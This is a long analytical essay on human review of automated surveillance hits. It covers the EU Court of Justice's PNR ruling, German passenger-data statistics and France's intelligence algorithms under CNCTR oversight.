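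Suppose a criterion picks out travellers who paid cash, booked the day before and took a roundabout route. The reviewer can confirm all three facts, but the judgment does not quite settle whether that is enough. Since the criteria must themselves target people who might reasonably be suspected, a unit could argue that matching a good criterion is enough to justify suspicion. The reviewer would then only be checking the data entry. The Court probably expected more, since it insisted on review because such matches are so often wrong, and a factually accurate match can still point to an innocent person.

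This rule of precedence matters mainly when the reviewer accepts a hit only in part, for example when the software has flagged a traveller on several grounds and the reviewer forwards the file with a note that only one of them is justified. If the reviewer rejects the hit entirely, the police never receive it, and if the reviewer accepts it in full, there is usually no disagreement to resolve.

In paragraph 180, the Court of Justice of the European Union added that the units, their data protection officers and the national supervisory authorities must have the staff and equipment to carry out their checks. It did not set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per hit. At the 2019 rate, a unit that received data on 100,000 passengers a day would have about 590 hits to review. Reviewing them in an eight-hour day would take about six people at five minutes per hit, or 37 at half an hour per hit.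 A government can therefore determine much of the quality of review through its staff budget, and a national court would find little in the judgment to measure that budget against.

### What travellers and judges may learn

The Court distinguished between what travellers can learn before and after a court case begins. While the authorities are still handling the matter, they must ensure that the person can understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to bring a case, but they need not reveal the criteria or programs themselves. The same applies to the criteria that reviewers use.

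In a court case, the judge must be able to examine the evidence, including the search criteria and how the programs apply them. The person concerned must be able to examine it too, except where state security is at risk. A unit that has recorded only that an analyst confirmed the hit will have trouble showing a judge what the analyst found.

But people can challenge a hit in court only if they know about it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* says the judgment apparently introduces a duty to notify people of positive matches. The Court did not state this duty explicitly, but its reasoning seems to require one, because people must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to challenge a hit. A customs search will at least make travellers suspect that something singled them out, but discreet observation will not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings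 together Europe's data protection authorities, recommends giving people comprehensive information in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It also accepts that exceptions may apply, and recommends that the authorities set clear rules for them.

### Why the software may not teach itself

In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples. Developers might give it the past bookings of known smugglers and of ordinary travellers, and let it adjust thousands of numerical weights until it can tell the two groups apart reasonably well. They can then freeze the weights, so that the program applies the same ones to every new booking, or let it keep adjusting them as new bookings arrive.

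Paragraph 194 of the judgment rules out software that can change its search criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. The directive allows searches against "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that software can change in this way are not pre-determined.

The next paragraph of the judgment adds an argument about opacity, which does not depend on the directive's wording. Hits that nobody can explain make human review redundant. They might also deprive flagged travellers of their right to an effective remedy, because the travellers could not show that the result was discriminatory.

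Whether the bar also covers a frozen model is open to dispute. Those who would allow one can point out that the Court defined the barred systems as "capable of modifying" their own criteria, which a frozen model cannot do. People can test a frozen model before use and decide whether to adopt it, so its criteria are pre-determined in the ordinary sense of the word. They can also argue that if the Court had meant to exclude every model learned from data, it would not have needed to describe systems that go on changing.

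On the other hand, the Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, and a frozen model is a product of machine learning. Opacity is an even stronger argument, because freezing a large neural network does not make it any easier for the reviewer to understand. The unit would also struggle to show that the network's criteria were targeted and specific, or that they took account of circumstances in the traveller's favour.

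| System | Can it change its own criteria? | Can a reviewer see why it flagged someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by staff | No | Yes |
| Short scorecard learned from data, then frozen | No | Usually |
| Large neural network, frozen | No | Rarely |
| Model that keeps learning without human control | Yes | Depends on the model |

Only the last row clearly falls within the definition in paragraph 194, but the reasons in paragraph 195 also count against the frozen neural network. The judgment is probably best read as allowing a frozen model only if a reviewer can reconstruct why it flagged a particular traveller. A short scorecard that gives, for example, two points for a cash payment and one for a late booking could meet that test. The Court has not said this, however, and a unit could reasonably argue that only the definition matters.

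The phrase "without human intervention or review" leaves another gap. A unit could retrain its model every month and have an official approve each new version. If the official cannot understand the model's weights, this approval adds very little, because an uninformed reviewer is then judging the whole model instead of a single hit.

Machine learning could be used more safely to help staff write the criteria. The directive lets units analyse old passenger data to create or update criteria, so software could look for patterns in those data and staff could decide which to turn into written rules. This would probably be lawful, because people would choose the criteria and could explain them to a reviewer. However, a rule can still carry over any bias in the data it was based on.

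Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approached self-learning software differently in February 2023, when it ruled on police data analysis in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to link and search separate police databases under a state law, and Hamburg had passed a similar one. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed such analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. It struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's stay in force on stricter terms until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

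The German judges treated self-learning software as one of several features that can make an analysis more intrusive, along with the amount and kind of data, but did not prohibit it. They held that a more intrusive analysis needs stronger grounds. A legislature that wants to let the police search on weaker grounds can reduce the intrusion by excluding such software. The judges were concerned about patterns that a machine generates as well as those it goes on refining, so freezing a model does not remove the concern, because the machine still found the pattern.

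The EU rule is stricter where it applies, because it holds however strong the grounds for suspicion are. But it rests partly on one word in one directive, so it does not automatically extend to other kinds of search. The argument about effective remedies could apply more widely, because the Charter guarantees them wherever EU law applies, including to France's algorithms for communications metadata.

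### Errors, bias and independence

A system might pass the Court's suitability test even if 50 of every 51 hits were wrong, because the Court set no limit on false positives.

The Court could reply that no single ratio would make sense. A traveller suffers much less if an analyst discards a false hit within minutes than if officers carry out a search at the gate, and a state may reasonably tolerate more false hits when it is looking for a bomber than for a smuggler. The Court also required the units to keep revising their criteria to reduce errors as they gain experience. This is a fair answer, but the units need feedback to make those revisions. They can count the hits they rejected themselves, but they rely on the police to tell them which confirmed hits were wrong, and the Commission found that in some countries the police rarely did.

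Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to detect than an ordinary mistake. *The grand gala of PNR litigations* warns that automated processing of passenger data can compound discriminatory practices, because it encodes assumptions about which personal characteristics go with which risks. The Commission argued in 2020 that criteria cannot be based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, because the units' systems block it. But a travel route or a choice of travel agency can stand in for ethnicity. The Court recognised this and banned indirect discrimination too, so a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

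Reviewers probably cannot enforce that ban. They see one file at a time, and each hit may look reasonable even if the criterion flags people of one origin far more often than others with the same travel habits. To detect the disparity, the unit would have to compare many hits and know the travellers' ethnicity or religion, information that the directive requires it to delete.

The Court can answer that it did not rely on reviewers alone. Data protection officers and national supervisory authorities may inspect the criteria and databases, and can look at the system as a whole. They would still need a way to estimate whom it affects, such as running the criteria on invented bookings that differ only in the detail being tested.

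The most awkward objection is that the Court did not require an independent check of hits. It accepted a check by the unit, which belongs to law enforcement and helped to write the criteria. Yet when the police ask a unit for passenger data after the journey, the Court requires prior approval by a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases. Whoever gives this approval must be a third party in relation to the authority that wants the data. The European Data Protection Board adds that an independent officer inside an authority that is not itself independent would in principle not be enough.

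One possible explanation is that judges could not examine every hit in time, because the software flags about one passenger in 170, often a day or two before departure. The Court may also have seen the reviewer's job as fundamentally different from a judge's, since a reviewer who rejects a hit keeps data from the police, while a judge who approves a request gives them access to it. Supervisory authorities and courts can step in later if the reviewer makes a mistake.

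Neither point fully answers the objection. Reviewers also confirm hits, which sends a named person's data to the police with no outsider involved. An independent body could improve on this by examining only a sample of the confirmed hits, which on the 2019 figures concern about one passenger in 900.

### What has happened since 2022

The case then returned to the Belgian Constitutional Court. The Court of Justice had ruled that the intelligence services could not use passenger data for their general monitoring work, and that the passenger information unit could not act as the independent authority that approves disclosure of older data. In October 2023 the Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law, but passenger screening continued.

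In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board reported that some member states had begun to adapt their systems to the judgment, but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It urged parliaments to write the judgment into national law, and noted that national data protection authorities could take action against rules incompatible with it.

The Board's statement is more specific about other matters than about review. It advises governments to reassess their selection of flights within the EU at least every six months as a general rule. It also says that units may keep a passenger's data beyond the first six months only if objective material links that person to terrorism or serious crime. A confirmed hit could supply such material, so a reviewer who confirms a hit carelessly may cause an innocent traveller's data to be kept for years.

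The Board repeats the requirement of reasonable suspicion for human review, and argues that the facts on which a unit targets travellers must be capable of supporting such a suspicion before the search begins. This makes sense as a demand on the search criteria, and would rule out patterns that rest on an officer's hunch. It cannot mean that the unit must suspect every passenger on a plane in advance, because then no general search would be possible. The statement contains no model review criteria and no guidance on caseloads, so each unit still has to work out for itself how to apply the most practical part of the judgment.

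To improve the quality of the data, the EU adopted two regulations in December 2024 that require airlines to send standardised identity details, such as date of birth and passport number, through a central EU router. For law enforcement, the requirement covers all flights to and from the EU and selected flights within it. The details should help reviewers to clear people who merely share a name with someone on a watchlist, but will help much less with travellers flagged because they fit a pattern. The European Commission expects the new system to take several years to build.

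Governments are also discussing whether to extend the search beyond air passengers. According to *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*, a January 2026 report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the Danish presidency of the Council proposed a working group on police access to data about ship passengers. It suggested that the working group also discuss long-distance trains, buses and automatic number-plate reading. The presidency acknowledged that several governments would rather consolidate the existing system first. It also raised the possibility of using travel data for border management and migration, which would go beyond the purposes that the Court accepted for the PNR Directive.

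The European Commission was due to publish its second evaluation of the directive in the summer of 2026, and heise online's *Surveillance of travel routes* reported that new legislative proposals were likely to follow. Meanwhile, the EU continues to pursue agreements with other countries. In July 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU conclude one with South Korea (*Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement*, 2026).

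Extending the screening to ferries or trains would add to the reviewers' work. At the 2019 rate, another 100 million passengers a year would produce about 590,000 more hits. If each took half an hour to review, analysts would need 295,000 more hours. Governments could pay for those hours, write narrower criteria, or give each hit less attention.

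## Passenger-data review in Germany, in numbers

Germany's passenger information unit is part of the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA). Left Party members of parliament regularly ask the government how many travellers the unit screens and with what results. The answers are detailed enough to follow a year's cases from the software to the airport. The latest answer, from June 2026, is the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

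### One year of cases

In 2025 the system received 627.9 million records on 176.9 million passengers. Frequent flyers can be counted several times, and airlines may send data on the same passenger and flight more than once. Software compares the records with two databases, the German police system INPOL and the Schengen Information System, and with pre-determined criteria, which are called patterns in Germany. It combines multiple matches for one passenger on one flight into a single case.

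The databases produced 242,427 cases and the patterns 4,615, together about one case for every 716 passengers. According to the government, staff reviewed them all. They passed on 100,406 to the Federal Police, customs or another authority and rejected the other 146,636 (59%).

Much of what the unit passed on, 76,204 notices, came from alerts on objects, probably mostly lost or stolen travel documents. The government has no figures on what officers did about these notices. For alerts on people, the government counts a measure only if officers found the passenger and confirmed that this was the person in the alert. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives the same figures for 2024.

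| Type of alert | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open check | 3,908 | 5,408 |
| Establishing someone's whereabouts | 2,233 | 2,848 |
| Observation or covert check | 2,363 | 2,549 |
| Arrest | 1,525 | 1,556 |
| Refusal of entry | 397 | 458 |
| Total | 10,426 | 12,819 |

The 2025 total amounts to one measure for every 13,800 passengers and one arrest for every 114,000.

It is harder to say how often a confirmed case led officers to the right person. Subtracting the object notices from the confirmed cases leaves about 24,000, and officers found and identified the wanted person roughly half that many times. The 24,000 is only a rough guide, because the unit can pass on up to five hits in one case, so notices and cases may not be counted the same way. The MPs also pointed out that the data include people who booked a flight but never took it, and officers at the gate will not find them however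 good the review was.

### Comparing the years

The federal government published similar figures for earlier years in *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland* and *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*.

| Year | Passengers | Flagged by software | Cases passed on | Measures on people | Arrests |
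|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 62.7 million | 309,696 hits | 46,958 | 8,844 | 1,052 |
| 2023 | 125.7 million | 383,778 hits | 68,856 | 9,800 | 1,484 |
| 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 cases | 89,982 | 10,426 | 1,525 |
| 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 cases | 100,406 | 12,819 | 1,556 |

Dividing the fourth column by the third implies that reviewers rejected 82% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. Most of this drop probably comes from a change in counting, rather than from much better software or much more lenient reviewers. Up to 2023, the government counted individual hits at the start of the process and cases at the end. Since 2024, it has counted cases at both stages.

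Each confirmed case in 2023 contained between one and three confirmed hits, so reviewers accepted between 68,856 and 206,568 of that year's 383,778 hits and rejected between 46% and 82%. The 2024 rate falls within that range. *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022) reports that the unit checked around 108,000 people in 2021. If that number corresponds to cases, staff rejected about 57% of them, which is close to the current rate. The result depends heavily on what one counts, since the same article puts false alarms at 88% that year.

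The later columns are easier to compare. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of passengers rose by 41% and the number of confirmed cases by 46%, but arrests rose by only 5%. Most of the growth in measures came from open checks, which nearly doubled from 2,800 to 5,408. Open checks may well be useful to the police, but they are weaker evidence than arrests that searching the data of another 51 million passengers was worth the intrusion on their privacy.

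Some of the figures need caution because they are identical in consecutive years. The government reported 616 arrests on flights within the EU for both 2023 and 2024, and put the unit's running costs, excluding staff, at 6,419.58 euros for both 2024 and 2025. Chance could explain the arrests and a fixed contract could explain the costs, but somebody may also have copied an old number.

### What a rejection means

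The 59% is not the software's error rate, because reviewers can reject cases for more than one reason. The traveller may merely have a similar name to a wanted person. But since February 2023 the unit has also applied the EU judges' requirement of a link between the offence and air travel, so a reviewer can discard a correct match if the offence lacks that link. The government does not publish the reasons for rejection, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 146,636 cases were mistakes.

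There is some evidence of confirmed cases that went wrong, but only for earlier years. In 2021 officers met 9,761 passengers because of alerts on people, and recorded 8,844 measures on passengers who turned out to be the person in the alert. The Bundesregierung did not explain the difference of 917, which may consist of people the reviewer had mistaken for somebody else, or partly of cases that required no action. The number of passengers with no recorded measure could also be higher than 917, because one person can be the subject of several alerts. The answers for 2023 to 2025 don't include the number of passengers met, so the same comparison isn't possible for those years.

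A correct match can also concern a fairly ordinary offence. Of the 8,844 alerts in 2021, 7,804 fell under a single heading of the German Passenger Data Act that covers offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The MPs objected that this heading could include minor frauds.

The system normally deletes a record after six months, but since December 2023 it may keep confirmed hits from the databases for up to five years, even if officers never meet the traveller. In 2025 it deleted 585.5 million records at the six-month limit and kept another 398,886 in "depersonalised" form, with the identifying details masked.

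### Eleven cases a day

The passenger information unit had 100 posts in June 2026, all of them filled. If all 100 employees reviewed cases, each would have had about 2,470 in 2025, or 11 a day in a 220-day working year. That leaves about 43 minutes per case, which should be enough to compare a name, a date of birth and a passport number.

But the people in these posts can't all spend their time on review. Staff also turn the police's requests for patterns into working searches and answer requests for old passenger data. The number of requests for old data rose from 4,805 in 2024 to 7,120 in 2025. The government lists two sections, one with 70 posts and one with 30, but doesn't describe what each does. If only the larger section reviewed cases, each person in it would have had 16 cases a day and half an hour for each.

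Averages also understate how busy the peak periods are. The system processed 62,363 flights within the EU in August 2025, compared with 37,795 in January. Cases also arrive unevenly through the day, and a reviewer has to finish before the plane lands if officers are to meet the passenger.

Staffing has not quite kept up with the work. The number of cases rose by 15% from 2024 to 2025, while the unit grew from 93 posts to 100, or about 8%, between October 2025 and June 2026. The unit has no vacancies, but it also has fewer budgeted posts than in mid-2024. It had then filled 95 of 132 budgeted posts, and by October 2025 the budget provided for only 93.

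Still, these figures do not suggest that reviewers are so short of time that they approve cases without reading them. Overload is probably not the German system's main weakness, unless far fewer people review cases than the number of staff posts implies.

### Checking a name and judging a journey

About 98% of the cases in 2025 came from the databases, so reviewers mainly checked the identity of a person or a document. According to *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers*, a hit first reaches the unit in depersonalised form, and the system then shows the personal data to the person handling it. False hits arise from similar spellings or a missing date of birth, and the software has had trouble with names transcribed from other writing systems.

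If the reviewers get such a case wrong, officers at the airport check again with the traveller and the passport in front of them. The Federal Police can also consult further files at that point, including the register of foreign residents and the visa database, according to the German government. An innocent traveller may be delayed and embarrassed, but officers will normally discover the mistake.

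Pattern cases lack most of these advantages. The Federal Police, customs or another authority requests a pattern in writing, listing features that raise suspicion and features that count against it. The unit turns the list into a search. Each pattern draws on several features and, according to the Bundesregierung, on concrete knowledge of how known offenders operate. Staff sometimes use old passenger data to narrow a pattern so that it catches fewer people, and they involve the unit's data protection officer when they do. In August 2022 no pattern was based on passenger data alone.

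The reviewer needs grounds for suspicion beyond the match itself. But the software has already checked the booking against both databases, the two most obvious places to look, and if the traveller produced only a pattern hit, it found nothing there. Rejecting the case may also mean disagreeing with the customs officers who wrote the pattern and know the smuggling methods better.

Airport checks are also less conclusive in the pattern cases. A customs search that finds drugs confirms the suspicion, but one that finds nothing could mean that the passenger is innocent or that the package is well hidden. These cases are a harder test of human review because they depend on judgement and mistakes are difficult to recognise even afterwards.

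The published totals are almost no use for judging how reviewers handle pattern cases, because there are so few of these cases. The overall rejection rate of 59% in 2025 would fit staff rejecting all 4,615 pattern cases and 58.6% of database cases, or accepting every pattern case and rejecting 60.5% of database cases. The tables of measures do not help either, since they cover only alerts on people.

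The small number of pattern cases does make careful review feasible. Even if a reviewer spent a whole working day on each one, the work would take only 21 posts, leaving about 14 database cases a day for each of the other 79. More time alone would not provide the missing information, but the government could hardly blame a superficial review on the volume of pattern cases.

### How long patterns run

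German law requires the unit to check each pattern at least every six months. The federal government listed 83 active patterns on 13 October 2025: 53 from the Federal Police, 27 from customs and three from the BKA. Half had been running for less than 180 days. Forty-one had been running for more than six months, 17 of them for more than a year and the oldest for 1,393 days.

That pattern began on 20 December 2021, so it should have gone through at least seven checks. A list from May 2024 includes a pattern with the same start date and a provisional end date of 14 June 2024. If it is the same pattern, the unit has kept extending it. This could be reasonable, since smugglers can use a route for years and a pattern that still helps find them should not expire just because it is old. But extension may also have become routine. Determining which is the case would require the pattern's record,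 such as how many people it flagged and how many of them the police had good reason to stop.

The turnover of the other patterns is more encouraging. Judging by start dates, only 12 of the 56 patterns active in May 2024 were still running 17 months later. The unit evidently retires patterns, although it may have altered some and restarted them with a new date. Pattern cases fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, from 6,831 to 4,615. Narrower patterns could explain the drop, but so could changes in the routes or crimes they target.

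There is no equivalent list for 2026 because the MPs cited the wrong question number. As in the year before, they asked how long "the patterns mentioned in question 9" had been running, but question 9 now dealt with transfers of data to other EU countries. The Bundesregierung replied that it could not answer because question 9 mentioned no patterns.

### The commissioner and the Wiesbaden court

In 2021, a year with 62.7 million passengers, the unit received only 952 requests from travellers to access, correct or delete their data. Legal challenges have come largely from campaigners. *Collection of PNR Data Under Judicial Scrutiny in Germany* (Wahl, 2019) reported that the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, announced actions in May 2019 before the administrative court in Wiesbaden and several civil courts.

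Emilio De Capitani, a former head of the secretariat of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, was one of the plaintiffs in Wiesbaden. He had booked a return flight from Brussels to Berlin. De Capitani (2019) argued in *Complaint and Application for a Temporary Injunction* that checking passengers against databases requires only a few details, such as name and date of birth. The Federal Police already collected such details on some flights and deleted them 24 hours after entry. He saw no need for the BKA to also hold his phone number, luggage details and payment information. He objected more strongly to the patterns, because they applied to people regardless of any previous conviction or particular danger.

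The 2025 figures give some support to the first argument, since databases produced nearly all the cases. In the same year, the Federal Police's separate system processed about 26.7 million records of basic identity and flight data and produced 20,161 hits on people and 5,561 on objects. This less intrusive search evidently finds wanted people too. The comparison is imperfect, because that system covers routes chosen for their risk and the figures count hits rather than people officers met and identified. Full booking records also reach the authorities earlier, and many patterns could not work without them. But defending the wider collection because patterns need it would require evidence of what the patterns achieve, which the public figures do not provide.

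In 2020 the Wiesbaden court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive and the German Act were compatible with the Charter. *German Court Asks CJEU about Compatibility of PNR Legislation* (Wahl, 2020) reports that the plaintiffs in the two cases wanted the BKA to delete their data, in one case for flights to a non-EU country and in the other for flights within the EU. After the EU judges narrowed the directive in the Belgian case, the Wiesbaden court ruled in 2022 that the mass screening lacked a legal basis. According to *BKA*, heise online's report on the 2024 figures, the ruling banned such searches but has had hardly any practical effect.

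The authorities changed their practice without waiting for a new statute. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, had advised that they must already apply the existing Act in line with EU law. During 2023 the BKA introduced the six-month limit, deleted its older stock of data and began training reviewers for the stricter individual checks. The government has not published the training material or the criteria reviewers apply.

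In a December 2022 press release, Ulrich Kelber, then Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, called for Germany to adapt the Act quickly (BfDI, *EDPB calls for implementation of the judgment on the PNR Directive*, 2022). In June 2024 the government was still discussing the amendment internally and had no timetable for it.

Since February 2023 the unit has screened flights within the EU only where a risk assessment supports it. At the end of that year the assessments covered 177 routes into Germany and 354 out of it. By the end of 2025 they covered 235 outgoing routes and every incoming one, so they no longer excluded any arriving passengers from screening. This may be lawful, because the EU judges allow broad coverage while a country faces a genuine terrorist threat.

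## France's algorithms on communications metadata

French intelligence agencies use software to search phone and internet metadata for hits. They may not learn whom a hit concerns until an outside commission has given its opinion and the prime minister has agreed. By contrast, when the German unit confirms a hit on a traveller, nobody outside law enforcement examines the case before the police receive it.

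Article L. 851-3 of France's Internal Security Code allows software to search metadata passing through the telecom networks for behaviour that could reveal a terrorist threat. Parliament created this power in July 2015 as an experiment and made it permanent in 2021. French officials call it "the algorithm". It is used to look for people the agencies have never heard of, whereas other surveillance powers inside France are directed at a particular person, even if the agency does not yet know the name.

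### From design to a name

Jourda (2026) describes the procedure in *Avis*, an opinion for the French Senate's law committee. One of six specialised intelligence services requests an algorithm, which takes about 18 months to design. The algorithm follows a finite list of instructions based on the services' operational experience. The instructions are secret, but a hypothetical one might look for phones that contact a known recruiter's number and then go silent for a week.

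The Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), the independent body that oversees French surveillance, then examines the design. Four of its nine members are parliamentarians, four come from France's two highest courts and one is a telecoms expert. Under the current text, published by the Journal officiel (2026), the CNCTR has 30 days to give the prime minister its opinion on a new algorithm. If it objects or misses the deadline, the prime minister can still authorise the algorithm, but nobody may run it until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled. The first authorisation lasts two months and each renewal lasts four. An agency that wants a renewal must report how many hits the algorithm produced and how relevant they were.

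The Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), an office under the prime minister, runs the search for the agencies and must immediately destroy any data that produce no hit. The agencies have no access to the data the algorithm searches.

Hits are anonymous. To find out who one concerns, the agency needs a second authorisation, specific to that hit, from the prime minister or a delegate, who must first obtain the CNCTR's opinion. If the request succeeds, the GIC identifies the person and collects the related data, which the agency may use for 60 days and must then destroy. To tap the person's phone as well, the agency must make a separate request, on which the CNCTR again gives an opinion.

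Unlike a passenger information unit, a French agency cannot read the data behind a hit until it has permission, so its analysts check the hit in detail after the GIC has identified the person. People outside the agency therefore review the hit first, when the least information is available.

According to Jourda, the second authorisation exists mainly to control the number of hits that reach the agencies, and to keep them from gaining access to masses of data if an algorithm malfunctions. If an algorithm that normally produces a few dozen hits suddenly produced 20,000, an analyst working alone would have access to all of them. With the second authorisation, the CNCTR would notice the surge in requests and could object before the agency saw any files.

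### What the EU judges required in 2020

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, challenged the decrees that implemented the 2015 law. The Conseil d'État referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which answered in October 2020. The Court considered the automated analysis a particularly serious interference because it covers everyone who uses a phone or the internet, including people with no connection to terrorism. It allowed such analysis on the conditions below, several of which it used again in its passenger ruling two years later.

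| Condition in *La Quadrature du Net* | French rule since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Terrorism; until July 2029 also threats to defence, foreign interference, and drug and arms trafficking |
| A time limit | Two months, then four months per renewal |
| Effective review of the authorisation by a court or independent body whose decision binds | CNCTR opinion; the Conseil d'État decides if the prime minister overrides it |
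| Specific, reliable and non-discriminatory models | The CNCTR examines the parameters; agencies report on the relevance of hits |
| Individual re-examination of each hit by a person before any adverse measure | A separate authorisation to identify the person |

The last row fits less well than it seems to, because Article L. 851-3 requires an authorisation for each identification but does not expressly require anyone to re-examine the hit on its merits. France can reply that the re-examination happens later. The Court's example of an adverse measure was the collection of someone's metadata in real time, so France may satisfy the condition if an analyst studies the case during the 60 days, before the agency asks for further surveillance. But by then the state has already identified the person and collected their data, which many people would regard as adverse enough.

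The Court also required the authorities to notify people they identify in this way, once notification no longer endangers the authorities' work. French law instead lets anyone ask the CNCTR to check whether they are under unlawful surveillance. The CNCTR then tells them that it has checked, without confirming or denying that there was any.

### The Conseil d'État's answer

The case returned to Paris, where the government asked the Conseil d'État to disregard the EU judgment, arguing that the Court had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused in April 2021, but it accepted that France faced a sufficiently serious threat and left the algorithms in place.

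The Conseil d'État objected to the identification step because the CNCTR's opinion was only advisory and the prime minister could override it. The judges annulled the decrees to the extent that they allowed identification, outside urgent cases, without prior approval from a court or an independent body whose opinion was binding. The prime minister had never overridden a negative opinion on access to connection data. Parliament chose not to make the opinions binding, but since July 2021 a prime minister who wants to override the CNCTR has had to wait for the Conseil d'État's ruling.

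The safeguards are weaker for identifying a particular person than for authorising an algorithm. The 2026 text rules out the exception for urgent cases when the prime minister authorises or renews an algorithm, but not when the prime minister authorises an identification. In an emergency, an agency could therefore apparently obtain a name against the CNCTR's advice while the judges were still considering the case. If the CNCTR gives no opinion on a new algorithm, the Conseil d'État must decide, but if it gives none on an identification, the ordinary rule applies and the law treats the opinion as given.

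### Web addresses, foreign interference and drug trafficking

Parliament at first allowed the algorithms to analyse only metadata, and only to detect terrorism. It has since extended both the data and the aims. In 2021 it added full web addresses, which the agencies had asked for because most communication had moved from the telephone network to the internet. A web address can contain an article's title or the words someone typed into a search engine, so it can reveal part of the content as well as the connection. French regulators call such data "mixed". In July 2024 Parliament added foreign interference and threats to national defence as aims, for a trial period.

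A 2025 law against drug trafficking was meant to extend the use of the algorithms to organised crime. Members of the left-wing opposition party La France insoumise tried to abolish the technique, calling it a form of mass trawling in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Parliament passed the extension, but the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, struck it down on 12 June 2025. The Conseil also struck down the existing permission to use web addresses, which nobody had asked it to review when Parliament introduced that permission.

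In the Conseil's reasoning, human oversight could not make up for a vague statute. The law let algorithms analyse web addresses on a large scale without limiting which addresses they could use, and relied on the CNCTR to keep the search within bounds. According to the official commentary that Jourda quotes, the Conseil did not rule out the use of web addresses permanently, but it wanted the legislature itself to define the data much more precisely instead of leaving the safeguards to CNCTR oversight alone.

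Parliament tried again in a military planning law of 16 August 2026. An algorithm may now use a web address in three cases: if it leads to material related to the threat, if there are serious reasons to think the material is used for the threat, or if the address has technical features that could reveal a threat. Jourda's examples are the pages of a terrorist group's website, search queries with telling keywords, and addresses typical of a particular kind of cyberattack. Her committee thought these limits met the Conseil's demands. The second case is still broad, because historians and worried parents may search for the same words as a recruit.

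The law also restored organised crime as an aim, limited mainly to serious trafficking in drugs, weapons and explosives and to laundering the proceeds. Unless Parliament renews them, all the newer aims will expire in July 2029, leaving only terrorism. The permission to use web addresses has no end date.

Fighting organised crime is the hardest of these aims to reconcile with EU law. The 2020 judgment allowed the automated analysis of everyone's metadata only against serious threats to national security. In April 2022, in a case about an Irish murder investigation, the Court refused to treat even particularly serious crime as such a threat. That ruling concerned the storage of metadata, not its automated analysis, and France could also argue that some drug gangs are now powerful enough to endanger the state. But the French statute does not require that degree of danger. A court that followed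 the Irish ruling would probably find this part of the statute incompatible with EU law, however carefully the CNCTR examined each hit.

### Few published numbers

Jourda reports that the authorities have put eight algorithms into service since 2017 and that six were still running in 2026. Parliament's intelligence delegation, a small group of members with access to secret material, told her committee that the results so far were uneven and some algorithms had not delivered what the agencies hoped for. The delegation thought it was too early to draw final conclusions because the algorithms take so long to calibrate.

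Her account does not include the number of hits, identifications or negative opinions. The state must have the number of hits, because every renewal application has to include it. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate even a rough rejection rate like the German one. The parameters need to be secret, or suspects would avoid them. Yearly totals would reveal much less, although an agency might worry that a very low number would reassure the people it is looking for.

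Parliament receives somewhat more information. In June 2026 the government sent a report on the counter-terrorism algorithms to the chairs of the law and defence committees of both chambers, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026). For the newer aims, the August law requires a separate report, with a version for the intelligence delegation that describes the algorithms. The first deadline, 1 July 2026, fell six weeks before the law was enacted because the drafters had carried the date over from the 2024 law.

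### Can the CNCTR judge a hit?

The CNCTR knows the software much better than most reviewers do. In practice it helps design the algorithms, although the law does not require this, and exchanges proposals with the agency and the GIC until the parameters are acceptable. The intelligence delegation insists that the algorithms are not a "black box", and if they really are lists of written instructions, the CNCTR can work out why an algorithm produced a hit. It can tell whether the hit falls within the approved purpose and whether the algorithm is flagging far more people than expected.

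It is much harder to tell whether the person behind a hit deserves suspicion, because, as with airline passengers, someone can fit a pattern without being a threat. Suppose an algorithm produces 50 hits in four months and five concern real threats. If all 50 look alike on the metadata, the CNCTR can either let the agency identify all 50 people, 45 of them innocent, or make it miss the five who are dangerous. To tell them apart, the CNCTR would need facts about the people that are unavailable under the procedure until after the decision.

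Anonymity protects innocent people from the agency, but it can also hide the harmless reason for a hit. An algorithm could easily produce a false positive for a journalist who reads a terrorist group's website every day for work. French law gives journalists, lawyers, judges and members of parliament extra protection against surveillance, but the CNCTR can hardly apply it to someone whose profession it does not know.

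Until 2026, the law gave the CNCTR access to the algorithms and to the data collected after an identification, but not expressly to all the data the algorithms searched. The August law added "permanent, complete and direct" access to the data used. This should help the CNCTR test an algorithm, though it cannot access this data immediately from its own offices, as it can with the data on identified people. The GIC must immediately destroy any data that produces no hit, so the CNCTR cannot later search it for threats that an algorithm missed.

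The algorithm may also have changed since the CNCTR approved it. Agencies often adjust parameters while a program runs, for instance by updating a list of phone numbers. The Assemblée nationale wanted important changes at renewal to go through the full procedure for new algorithms. The Senate committee preferred to let the CNCTR decide case by case which changes need a new opinion, and the final law omits the Assemblée's rule. Agencies must still tell the CNCTR about every change.

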